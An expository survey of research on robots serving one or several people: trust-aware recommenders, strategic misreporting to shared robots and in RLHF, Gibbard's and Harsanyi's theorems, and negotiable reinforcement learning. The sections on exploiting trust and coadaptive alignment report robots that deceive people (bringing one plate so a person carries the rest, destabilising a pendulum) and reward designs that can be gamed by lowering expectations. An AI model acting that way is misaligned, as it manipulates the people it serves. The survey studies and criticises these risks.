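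When the robot started with no information about the person's weights, adopting those weights significantly improved workload, trust, agreement and intention to rely on the recommender. Learning the weights without adopting them left trust almost unchanged. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* had already reported the highest trust for the adaptive strategy, and its test statistics imply 12 participants.

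Performance combined the soldier's remaining health and the remaining time, weighted by the participant's slider setting. It did not differ significantly in either experiment, although people in the second believed they had done better with the adaptive recommender. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest that those 24 people could usually decide for themselves from the information on the screen, so they acted much the same way whichever recommender they had. The adaptive one more often recommended what they were going to do anyway. If they are right, this agreement is why trust rose, and the higher trust is not evidence that the advice was better.

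Bhat and colleagues also ran simulations, in which mismatched weights damaged trust mainly when threats were common. Matching weights did not guarantee trust. For example, suppose a person and a recommender both put a weight of 0.9 on health and 0.1 on time, at a site with a 30% chance of a threat, where an injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10 before weighting. Going in unprotected has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 10 × 0.3 = 2.7, and waiting for the armoured robot has a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the recommender is right to advise waiting. But 70% of the time there is no threat, and a person who judges the advice by its outcome will then trust the recommender less.

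From results like this, Bhat and colleagues conclude that complete alignment may not be best for very risk-averse people, and suggest looking for a middle ground. But in this example, a middle ground could mean that the robot gives worse advice, by the person's own weights, in order to look better afterwards. Reminding the person of the odds would address the same problem more honestly.

### Exploiting trust

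A robot that predicts trust can also use those predictions in its planning. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a similar search mission with people who do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. A robot that maximized only the task reward would sometimes recommend the lower-reward action so that a distrustful person would choose the other, and could earn more reward by lowering trust first. Guo and colleagues corrected this with a bonus for gaining trust, which shrinks as the mission goes on. A robot in their simulation can gain trust only by giving recommendations that prove correct, but outside the simulation the same bonus would also reward any other way of gaining trust.

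*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how deception can arise without anyone programming it. A person and a robot have two turns to put plates on a table. Each can bring up to two plates per turn, but they cannot both carry at once. Both earn 1 point for every plate on the table at the end. Bringing u plates in a turn carries a penalty of θu², where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

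| | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person trusts what the robot's actions suggest | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

A second plate in the same turn adds 3θ to the cost, so a straightforward robot would stop at one plate only if θ were above 1/3. A trusting person who sees the robot carry only one plate concludes that carrying is hard for it and takes over. The robot gains 0.4 points and the person loses 2.

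Suspicion helps only if the person also knows something about the robot. In the same paper, a fully rational person who is already confident that the robot's costs are low is not fooled, and the robot brings all four plates. But if a fully rational person thinks every θ from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, the robot can bring just one plate and the person will carry the rest.

A robot can sometimes mislead a person without leaving them worse off. In a simulation of a robot and a person pushing a table together, the robot first pulled the table away from the goal to convince the person to take over, and both ended with lower costs than under the two alternative strategies. Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can stop a patient from practising.

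Ten people then balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot that sometimes unbalanced it on purpose. People put in more effort, as intended, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. Participants wrongly concluded that the robot's goal was not to keep it upright. Yet they rated their understanding of this robot at 5.05 out of 7, not significantly below the 5.45 they gave a robot that simply helped. Asking people whether they understand a robot may therefore not reveal that it has misled them.

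### Coadaptive value alignment

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose to build this influence into the robot's planning openly. Their model is a POMDP whose state has two parts: e, the visible state of the task, and p, the person's hidden internal state, such as trust, expectations and comfort. The robot estimates p from cues such as speech, posture and facial expression. Its actions change both parts, and so does doing nothing, since a long wait can erode trust. The reward also has two parts:

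R(e, p, a) = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩

One measure is progress on the task and the other is the person's satisfaction. The same policy may not be best for both, so someone has to decide how to balance them. For example, a robot might work more slowly for a while to rebuild a user's trust.

The second part of the reward depends on something the robot can change. Tsoi and colleagues call this problem "influential inseparability": a robot that can influence someone's mental state for good can use the same mechanism to do harm. Their suggestion that a robot might create a pleasant surprise by exceeding low expectations illustrates the problem. If satisfaction were measured by how many minutes before the promised time dinner was ready, a robot that promised 15 minutes and took 12 would score 3. If it promised 25 minutes instead, it would score 13 for the same dinner.

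The evidence so far is slight. In a preliminary case study, researchers told students to drive a Spot, a four-legged robot, through obstacles either competently or incompetently. The instruction correlated with how competent the robot seemed to observers who did not know the instruction (0.69) and to the drivers (0.78). This shows that people notice how well a robot moves. No robot in the study estimated or adapted to anyone's mental state, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's values changed.

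Tsoi and colleagues name two possible safeguards but have built neither: a limit on how fast the robot may change someone's trust, and a term in its objective that protects the person's autonomy. The limit would still allow slow manipulation, and it could block changes that ought to be fast. If the robot breaks an heirloom, Ana's trust should fall at once, but a limit that treated all changes alike would give the robot a reason to reveal the damage gradually.

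### Whether a robot should shape preferences

The main argument for modelling robots' influence on people, made by Tsoi and colleagues, is that robots have this influence even if the model omits it, and designers cannot constrain an effect they have not represented. People's first preferences can also rest on poor information, as with the partner who doesn't know where the robot's sensors point.

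The objection is that prediction gives the robot a new way to prevail over the person, and the designer usually decides what counts as better. Modelling trust makes both safeguards and the plate trick possible, but so far researchers have demonstrated only the trick.

A robot's influence on people is easier to defend when it concerns facts. In *Follow Me*, people ranked factual and contestable concepts before and after interacting with a robot that used a language model. Their rankings moved towards the robot's more on factual matters than on contestable ones. This is more reassuring than the reverse, but moving towards the robot on a factual matter is an improvement only if the robot is right.

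Few studies have tested whether working with a robot changes people's weights. Bhat and Shi had data that could begin to answer this, since participants set the slider before each of three missions, but they used the settings to score performance and did not report whether the settings changed.

One useful test is whether the robot's influence would still work if the robot disclosed it. A robot could still change someone's mind by saying "I should face the door because my sensors point forwards", but probably not by saying "I brought one plate so that you would carry the rest". In Losey and Sadigh's example, the robot brings every plate once the person knows the robot's true cost.

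Even with disclosure, a robot can wear people down. Under the bounded-memory model, someone with an adaptability of 0.25 has an 82% chance of giving in within six steps, without having learned anything. A robot that serves several people with conflicting wishes could exploit this by pressing whoever gives in most easily.

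## Several people with different wishes and a reason to exaggerate

People who share a robot can also put pressure on it, by overstating what they want. Fickinger and colleagues study this problem in the multi-principal assistance game. It has N people, each with a private reward function Rᵢ, and one robot that tries to maximize a social welfare function of all N rewards. They use the sum, so the robot looks for the course of action τ that maximizes

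R₁(τ) + R₂(τ) + … + R_N(τ)

Each person wants the τ that maximizes their own Rᵢ. Someone who misleads the robot can therefore gain at the others' expense, whereas in the standard assistance game they would only hurt themselves.

Suppose Ana and Ben tell the crockery robot their weights, and Ben claims (0, 1) instead of his true (0.2, 0.8).

| Plan | Sum if both are honest | Sum if Ben claims (0, 1) | True value to Ben |
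|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | **1.1** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 0.9 | **1.1** | 0.8 |

The robot switches from Fast to Careful. Ben's true reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, Ana's falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the true total falls from 1.1 to 0.9. Requiring each person's weights to add up to one doesn't prevent this, and Ben gets the same result by claiming any weight on speed below 0.1. If Ana retaliates by claiming (1, 0), all three plans score exactly 1.0 and the robot has no basis for choosing among them.

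In this example, the worst-off rule would have stopped Ben, who could not get Careful under it whatever he claimed. But the rule does not always stop people from gaining by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with two people whose weights are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and two options with features (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0). If both people are honest, the rule picks the first option, worth 0.5 to each. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature by claiming weights of (1, −1), the rule picks the second option, and that person gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

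### Gibbard's theorem

A designer might hope to find a cleverer rule. In 1978 Allan Gibbard proved that the choice is very limited. His theorem covers any procedure in which each person makes a move and the combination of moves settles the outcome, possibly with the help of a lottery. A procedure is straightforward if everyone has one best way to act whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that every straightforward procedure is a random mixture of two kinds:

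- procedures that can only ever produce two outcomes
- procedures in which one person alone chooses from a fixed menu of outcomes or lotteries

A vote between Fast and Careful, with Middle ruled out in advance, belongs to the first kind. Tossing a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben picks the plan is a mixture of the second kind. With the coin toss, Ana and Ben each do best by naming their real favourite, but the robot never chooses Middle, and the expected total is 1.0 instead of 1.1.

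The theorem applies to robots because the moves don't have to be ballots. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, each person demonstrates the task once, and the robot infers a reward from all the demonstrations and acts on it. If there are finitely many states, actions and time steps, there are finitely many possible demonstrations and robot behaviours, so the whole process, including the learning algorithm, is a procedure of the kind Gibbard studied. The theorem also requires, as a technical condition, that each demonstration be the best choice for a range of preferences and not just for one exact set of values.

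Economists usually get around the theorem by considering only certain kinds of preferences or by charging people money. Fickinger and colleagues set both methods aside, because rewards in real tasks can take many forms and people don't usually pay a robot to favor them. The remaining hope is that people will find it too hard to work out which lie would help them most.

### Calculating the best lie

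This hope fails for feature matching, a widely used family of methods for learning from demonstrations. The robot treats all the demonstrations as noisily rational choices made with one shared set of weights, and finds the weights that make them most likely. At the solution, the features of the robot's own behaviour equal the average over the demonstrations:

expected f(robot) = [f(τ₁) + … + f(τ_N)] / N

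Someone who knows this can work backwards. If f* stands for the features they want the robot's behaviour to have, their ideal demonstration satisfies

f(τᵢ) = N·f* − (sum of everyone else's features)

Suppose Ana demonstrates ten trips and makes eight of them fast. Ben wants the robot to make four in ten fast, because only four loads in ten are sturdy. If he demonstrates that honestly, the robot makes six in ten fast. By the formula, he should instead demonstrate 2 × 4 − 8 = 0 fast trips, and the robot then makes four in ten fast, as he wants. If Ana anticipates this, she makes all ten of hers fast, and the robot makes five in ten fast.

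Often no possible demonstration has the required features, so the liar looks for the one that comes closest. Fickinger and colleagues turn this search into a least-squares problem with linear constraints. The unknowns are how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state at each moment. Standard software solves such problems in polynomial time, so the computing time does not grow exponentially with the size of the task.

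The calculation requires knowing what the others will demonstrate. If Ben shows no fast trips because he expects Ana to show eight, but she shows only four, the robot makes two in ten trips fast, fewer than he wanted.

In a companion paper, Fickinger and colleagues ran this attack on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 time steps, and found that the strategic person's best reply depended on the other person's weights. The strategic person's own weights were (0.9, 1, 0). When the other person's weights were (1, 0, 0), the best reply was an honest demonstration, but when they were (0, 0, 1), the best reply the solver found was a misleading one.

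### Demonstrations that pay the demonstrator

So far, lying costs nothing. But if Ben demonstrates by carrying his own crockery, a misleading demonstration means carrying it in a way he likes less. Fickinger and colleagues call a procedure "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work. Each person then chooses the demonstration that maximizes

β·Rᵢ(τᵢ) + expected Rᵢ(robot's behaviour)

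Here β measures how much the demonstration itself matters to the person compared with what the robot does afterwards, not how rational the person is. The main result is that if rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, and β is greater than M, every procedure is straightforward, including ones that Gibbard's theorem would otherwise rule out.

With whole-number rewards, a person who gives a demonstration that is not their best loses at least 1 point, which counts as β. The most they can gain by changing the robot's behaviour is M, so no lie is worth it if β exceeds M.

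This argument works only if M is the most that the robot's entire run can be worth. Fickinger and colleagues define M as the largest reward for a single step, which is too small for longer tasks. If each of ten steps is worth 0 or 1, a lie that loses a person 1 point could gain them 10 from the robot, so β would have to exceed 10, not just 1. In general, a run of T steps requires β > M·T. The result also leaves a small gap, because a person with two equally good demonstrations can choose between them strategically without losing any points.

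If rewards are not whole numbers, the bound becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest difference between anyone's best reward and their next best. The bound grows without limit as people get closer to indifference between the two.

A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider a plurality vote with three people and three options, in which a random draw breaks ties and each person's values add up to 1. A lie can help only if the other two people vote for the voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes that option win. With values u₁, u₂ and u₃ in descending order, lying pays when

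u₂ − 1/3 > β·(u₁ − u₂)

Someone with values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gains 0.067 by lying if the vote itself has no consequences. At β = 1 the lie also causes a loss of 0.1, so honesty is better. Lying can be beneficial for 1/3 of all possible sets of values at β = 0 and for 1/9 at β = 1. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3(1 + 2β)) for any β, which is about 1.6% at β = 10 and never reaches zero. The people who can still gain by lying are nearly indifferent between their top two options.

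The researchers also tested a grid of β values with one honest person and one strategic one. Above a β of about 100, the strategic person did best by being honest, and the pair's total reward from the robot's behaviour rose significantly. That figure is hard to interpret outside the experiment because the solver weighed the demonstrator's reward against a squared distance between features, not against the reward the robot would bring. A β of 100 therefore does not mean a hundred demonstrations for each robot run.

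### Taking turns at the controls

The companion paper expresses β as a quantity a designer can count. In its bandit game, several people take turns operating the robot. Each person knows how much they value each option, but the robot observes only their choices. After everyone has had T turns, the robot records each person's most frequent choice as their vote and carries out the option with the most votes.

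To make the robot record a false favourite, a person must choose something other than their real favourite in at least half of their turns. If their best option is worth at most C and beats the next best by at least ε, that costs at least T·ε/2, while the most they can gain from the robot's single action is C. Honesty is therefore the best policy when

T > 2C/ε

Ben's best plan is worth 0.8 to him and his second best is worth 0.5, so his threshold is 2 × 0.8/0.3, or about 5.3. Ana's is 4.5. Six turns each would be enough to keep both of them honest, without a dictator and without ruling out Middle in advance.

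But this covers only one load carried by the robot. If the robot will carry a thousand loads in the same way, the possible gain is a thousand times larger, and Ben would need more than 5,300 turns. People buy robots to avoid work, so few owners would accept the condition that guarantees honesty. The condition suits cases where people do most of the work anyway and the robot helps a little, or where the robot keeps learning from work they would have done regardless.

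The bound describes only the worst case. The general version has to hold for every procedure, including absurd ones designed to reward a particular lie, and it assumes people will lie for any gain, however small. Real people may be too honest, too busy or too poorly informed to do so.

There is some evidence that people adapt what they show a learning system, even when their choices have direct consequences for them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports the first large-scale study to measure this through changes in behaviour rather than surveys. It found that users change what they choose in order to shape what an algorithm recommends later. These users were influencing their own recommendations, not competing over a shared decision, so the study does not show how often people exaggerate against one another. But it weakens the assumption that people's ordinary choices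 are honest demonstrations simply because they have to live with the results.

Fickinger and colleagues' real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to mix racist comments into its conversation. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. Those consequences would probably have deterred the pranksters, but they would also discourage some people from honestly demonstrating wishes that are unpopular with their colleagues.

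### What an honest demonstration leaves unknown

Even if people were completely honest, the robot would not learn enough from their demonstrations to maximize the sum of their values. Fickinger and colleagues give an example in which two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Each person demonstrates a different favourite, but the middle option is best for the pair, with a total of 0.8 against 0.6 for either favourite. If the values were (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), the two people would honestly give the same demonstrations as before, but the middle option would be the worst choice, with a total of 0.2 against 0.9.

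In the bandit game, a robot that explores first and then commits to an option loses nothing when it works with one honest and perfectly rational person. With several such people, its total loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because further turns give it no new information.

To learn more than people's favourites, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it. People who prefer rewards sooner will then choose options in order of preference. An option earns 1 point for being someone's first choice, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Half the time the robot picks an option uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its points. The best possible total is then at most some multiple of the expected total, and this multiple grows roughly as √(M log M) for M options. For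 Ana and Ben, the procedure picks Fast 35% of the time, Middle 30% and Careful 35%, which is barely different from drawing lots. The guarantee protects against terrible outcomes in large problems but does little in small ones. Rankings also leave out how strongly people hold their preferences, so the two pairs of people in the example above would rank the options the same way.

Pooling people's comparisons creates a related problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same pooled data can come from populations with very different welfare. Suppose a group's choices split 50–50 between two options. Everyone might be indifferent, or one person in four might strongly prefer the first option and pick it 95% of the time, while the other three mildly prefer the second and pick the first 35% of the time. In the second case, the noisily rational model implies that the one person's preference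 is almost five times as strong as each of the others', so the first option has the higher total welfare.

Keeping each person's answers separate would help, because the robot could then estimate how strongly someone prefers their first choice from how often they slip and pick another. In the noisily rational model with the usual β = 5, someone with values (0.6, 0.4, 0) picks their second choice 26% of the time, and someone with (0.9, 0.1, 0) does so only 2% of the time. But a person who knows that the robot measures strength this way can exaggerate by always picking their first choice.

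### Exaggeration in learning from human feedback

That trick works against the standard way of training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a single reward to comparisons pooled from many people, often called labelers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that if labelers answer with noise, a labeler always gains by exaggerating. Answering as if their preferences were twice as strong gets them a better result than answering honestly, and answering as if they were three times as strong gets a better one still.

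Suppose Ana and Ben repeatedly compare Fast with Careful, and both answer noisily with β = 1. Ben picks Careful 65% of the time and Ana picks it 31% of the time. A robot trained on their pooled answers, and acting with the same probabilities, chooses Careful 48% of the time. If Ben exaggerates by answering "Careful" every time, that rises to 66%. Few people would call this lying, since Ben does prefer Careful. If Ana then answers "Fast" every time, the robot chooses each plan half the time and has no information left about who cares more.

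Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this last case is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting. With noiseless answers, pooled RLHF has the same average effect as choosing a labeler at random for each question and following that person's preference. Labelers can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an option because their answers carry no information about strength.

People can also gain by misreporting the order of their preferences, because an unrestricted reward fitted to plentiful noiseless comparisons ranks options by Borda score. If a third person ranks the plans as Ana does and Ben is honest, Fast wins. If Ben pretends that Middle is his favourite, Fast and Middle tie, so he has an even chance of getting Middle, which is worth 0.5 to him, instead of Fast, which is worth 0.2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this behaviour as an unsolved problem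 and argues that collecting feedback should count as mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape people's incentives.

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, all but one of the labelers care about a single feature. The remaining labeler claims to care intensely about another feature, which nobody actually values. This one false report makes a method that maximizes the total reported reward choose an option worth almost nothing to the group instead of the best one.

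### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues then use Gibbard's theorem to show how much welfare can be lost by preventing this. With k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves only 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Suppose five people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice gives a total welfare of 4.95, while letting one person decide, whether fixed in advance or drawn at random, gives about 1. More data does not reduce the loss, because it comes from people's incentives rather than errors in estimating what they want.

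Their own remedy leaves a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeler's weights separately, takes the median for each feature and then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data. Suppose three people's weights on background music are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. If the first person claims −10, a method that adds the weights would turn the music off, but the median stays at 0.1. With d features and n comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

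The guarantee assumes that the robot can set each feature independently. That is plausible for music and lighting, but the crockery robot can't move faster without being less careful, and people disagree most often about trade-offs like this. The welfare guarantee also relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows, which happens if people's weights are spread evenly around the average. But if 70% of people slightly like the music (0.1) and 30% hate it (−0.9), the median stays at 0.1 and the average at −0.2 however many people take part, so the robot keeps playing the music despite the negative average.

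Wojtowicz and colleagues break the decision into separate questions with two possible answers each. If each person's reward is the sum of their rewards from the separate questions, the designer can settle each question by a vote that ignores how strongly people feel, and nobody gains by voting against their real preference. This fits Gibbard's exception for procedures with only two outcomes.

They also used data from four sets of real choices to measure how much welfare would be lost by ensuring honesty. The table shows the loss from following a randomly chosen person instead of maximizing the sum. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

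| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which language model response is better | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

In theory the loss can be nearly total, and it is largest when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. In practice the losses were smaller but still substantial, and they grew as people disagreed more. The percentages depend on how the researchers measured strength of preference. They inferred it from how well each person's choices fitted a consistent set of weights, so someone who answered carelessly counted as caring less.

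A weaker guarantee may be easier to live with. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, do not try to make honesty the best policy for everyone. They limit how far a group that shares a favourite can raise that option's probability by lying:

probability of the group's favourite ≤ γ₁ × (group's share of the population) + γ₂

where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. With γ₁ = 0.75, a group that makes up 20% of the population could never push its favourite above 40%. Following a random person's favourite would give the tightest limit, 20%, but Kim and colleagues show that pooled comparisons don't reveal how many people favour each option. Suppose half of a group prefers Fast, then Middle, then Careful, and the other half has the opposite order. In another group, half prefers Middle, then Fast, then Careful, and the other half again has the opposite order. Every comparison splits 50–50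 in both groups, yet nobody in the first has Middle as a favourite and half of the second does. Their method therefore works out which population shares are consistent with the data and keeps the robot's choices close to those.

### When someone can check the answer

Honest reports are much easier to get when they concern facts. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation service that asks drivers which of two traffic descriptions is right. Road sensors later reveal the answer, and the service gives more weight to drivers whose reports were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that drivers who want influence then do best by reporting what they believe. Over T rounds, the service's total extra loss compared with relying on the most accurate driver grows only as √T, so the average per round shrinks towards zero.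 Under the median rule this average does not shrink, because the median never gives full weight to the best-informed driver.

The proof depends on what the drivers want. Someone who would like an empty road to themselves might falsely report a traffic jam and accept the loss of influence. The proof also depends on sensors to check the reports, and no sensor can check a person's tastes. A household robot could use this method to learn whose warnings about wet floors to believe, since it can check the floor, but it could not later measure whether Ben's weight on care was really 0.8.

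## People who disagree about facts as well as goals

People who share a robot often disagree about both facts and tastes. Suppose Ana and Ben must decide today how the robot will carry the plates tomorrow. They have their usual weights on speed and care, and they also disagree about the probability of rain, which Ana puts at 0.9 and Ben at 0.3. Rain doesn't affect the plates, but both may still prefer a robot whose plan depends on whether it rains.

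This result comes from negotiable reinforcement learning, which Critch (2017) introduced in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for two parties who jointly build or buy a machine. Critch wanted to make it easier for countries or companies to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones, but the mathematics applies equally to a couple with a household robot.

### Harsanyi's theorem

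The standard argument for giving a shared robot a weighted sum of people's rewards is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three conditions:

- Each person ranks gambles consistently, as if maximizing an expected reward.
- The robot does the same.
- If everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the robot.

The value the robot places on any plan must then have the form

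V(plan) = c + w₁V₁(plan) + w₂V₂(plan) + …

where c is a constant. Each w here measures how much a person counts, not how much a feature counts, and it stays the same in every situation. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that these conditions allow negative weights. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the robot may do the opposite of what the sociopath wants. A stronger condition, that the robot prefers whatever everyone prefers, rules this out.

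The theorem supports using the sum, rather than the Nash product, for every decision. If one plan gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, and another gives Ana 0 and Ben 1, both have a product of 0, but a coin toss between them gives each person an expected 0.5, for a product of 0.25. A robot that ranks gambles consistently cannot prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Many people would still call the coin toss fairer. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts economists' long-running argument about the theorem's ethical meaning.

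The theorem also requires everyone, including the robot, to assign the same probabilities to events. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions this condition only in a footnote to its account of how AI researchers use the theorem.

### Why fixed weights fail

Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* what goes wrong when people don't share beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

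If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to the split.

No robot with fixed weights would offer them this deal. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it always splits the cake, and above 2/3 it always gives Alice all of it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but even if the robot broke the tie by colour, one of them would expect at most 20.

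### Deriving the changing weights

The replacement starts from a geometric fact. A robot can draw lots before it begins and then follow whichever policy the draw selects, so it can achieve any average of two achievable pairs of expected rewards. The achievable pairs therefore form a convex region, with no dents in its edge. Every Pareto optimal policy lies on that edge, and every point on the edge maximizes a weighted sum for some pair of weights:

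w₁·E₁[R₁] + w₂·E₂[R₂]

E₁ is the average under Ana's beliefs and E₂ is the average under Ben's, because each of them uses their own beliefs to decide whether to accept the policy.

Each average adds up what the person expects after every possible observation o, multiplied by the probability they give to that observation. The robot's action after seeing o affects only this part of the total:

w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[R₁ | o] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[R₂ | o]

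The robot can choose a different action for each observation, so it maximizes this expression separately for each one. In effect, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability they had given to what it then observed. Rescaled so that the weights add up to one, Ana's becomes

new w₁ = w₁·P₁(o) / [w₁·P₁(o) + w₂·P₂(o)]

The same step applies after every later observation. If Ana and Ben have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights never change, so the result is Harsanyi's rule.

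Critch's proof uses the fact that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Critch imagines a hidden coin that decides between two worlds. In one, events follow Ana's beliefs and only her reward counts, and in the other the same is true of Ben. A policy is Pareto optimal if it is best for a single planner who cannot see the coin, and the planner's belief about the coin serves as the weights. The coin is fictional, because rain is not evidence that speed matters more than care. But Critch suggests that someone who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

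### The crockery and the rain

Let Ana and Ben start with weights of 0.5 each.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Probability Ana gave this | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability Ben gave this | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ana's new weight | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Ben's new weight | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Score of Fast | **0.725** | 0.288 |
| Score of Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of Careful | 0.275 | **0.713** |

The robot picks Fast if it rains and Careful if it doesn't. If the forecasts were swapped, with Ben giving rain a probability of 0.9 and Ana 0.3, rain would leave Ana with a weight of 0.25 and Ben with 0.75, and the robot would pick Careful.

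Always choosing Middle is worth 0.5 to each person. Ana expects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 from the policy that depends on the rain, and Ben expects 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. Both therefore prefer the policy that depends on the rain in advance, for the same reason that two people with different forecasts are happy to bet.

Then it rains, and Ben gets 0.2. He and Ana now agree about the weather, but her extra weight remains. He may well wish he had insisted on Middle, and he has a reason to withdraw from the arrangement if he can. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract helps only if people still honour it after its bets are settled.

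### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested a small robot of this kind on a simulated frozen lake. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice would send a fifth of its moves off course.

In the first run the ice was not slippery. The robot set off towards goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Each success multiplied the odds in the first person's favour by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight successes raised them about sixfold. In the second run the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. The first person had given that a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero at once and the robot went to goal 2.

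Desai and colleagues also asked how much reward the losing person would expect as the journey went on, since someone who expects nothing more from a robot may stop cooperating. At each step they ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey, using the loser's beliefs. On the firm ice, the second person's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned, then dropped sharply. On the slippery ice, the first person lost hope of a reward at the first slip.

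These runs confirm that the rule behaves as the theorem predicts, but they don't test whether anyone would accept it. The two people were represented only by numbers, and the robot knew their beliefs and rewards from the start. The reviewers for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, asked for more varied experiments. One reviewer objected that the method was not reinforcement learning, because the robot plans with models it already has and learns nothing from rewards.

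### People who differ in patience

Weights may also have to change because people value the future differently. Pitis illustrates this with one person's two competing goals, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only a tenth. Viewed from today, the plans are worth:

| Plan | Total value |
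|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same answer tomorrow, so someone who recalculates each morning plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. If a robot must respect any mixture of time preferences, it cannot both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and stick to its plans with a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so it has to remember something about the past. In this example, it could keep counting from the day it made the plan. Play is then worth 0.50 and work 0.30 on the first day, but play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27 on the second, so the robot switches to work and stays there. Pitis's general solution needs only one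 extra number for each goal. A household robot would face the same problem if Ana were less patient than Ben.

### Fallback options and the starting weights

The theorem does not determine the starting weights. A robot that serves only Ana is Pareto optimal, since any change that helps Ben would make her worse off, but Ben would never agree to buy it. Critch says that a satisfactory theory must also account for what each person could get if the negotiations failed.

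John Nash's bargaining theory of 1950 offers one way to do this. It picks the agreement with the highest product of gains over the fallbacks d₁ and d₂:

(E₁[R₁] − d₁) × (E₂[R₂] − d₂)

No agreement may leave anyone below their fallback. The formula is again the Nash product, but each person's utility is now measured from their fallback. In an example that ignores the weather for now, Ana would get nothing without the robot, while Ben could get 0.45 by carrying his own plates.

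| Plan | Product if both fallbacks are 0 | Product if Ben's fallback is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.18 | Ben refuses |
| Middle | **0.25** | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| Careful | 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.35 = **0.035** |

The bargain moves from Middle to Careful. Ben's tastes haven't changed, but he now has less to lose if the talks fail.

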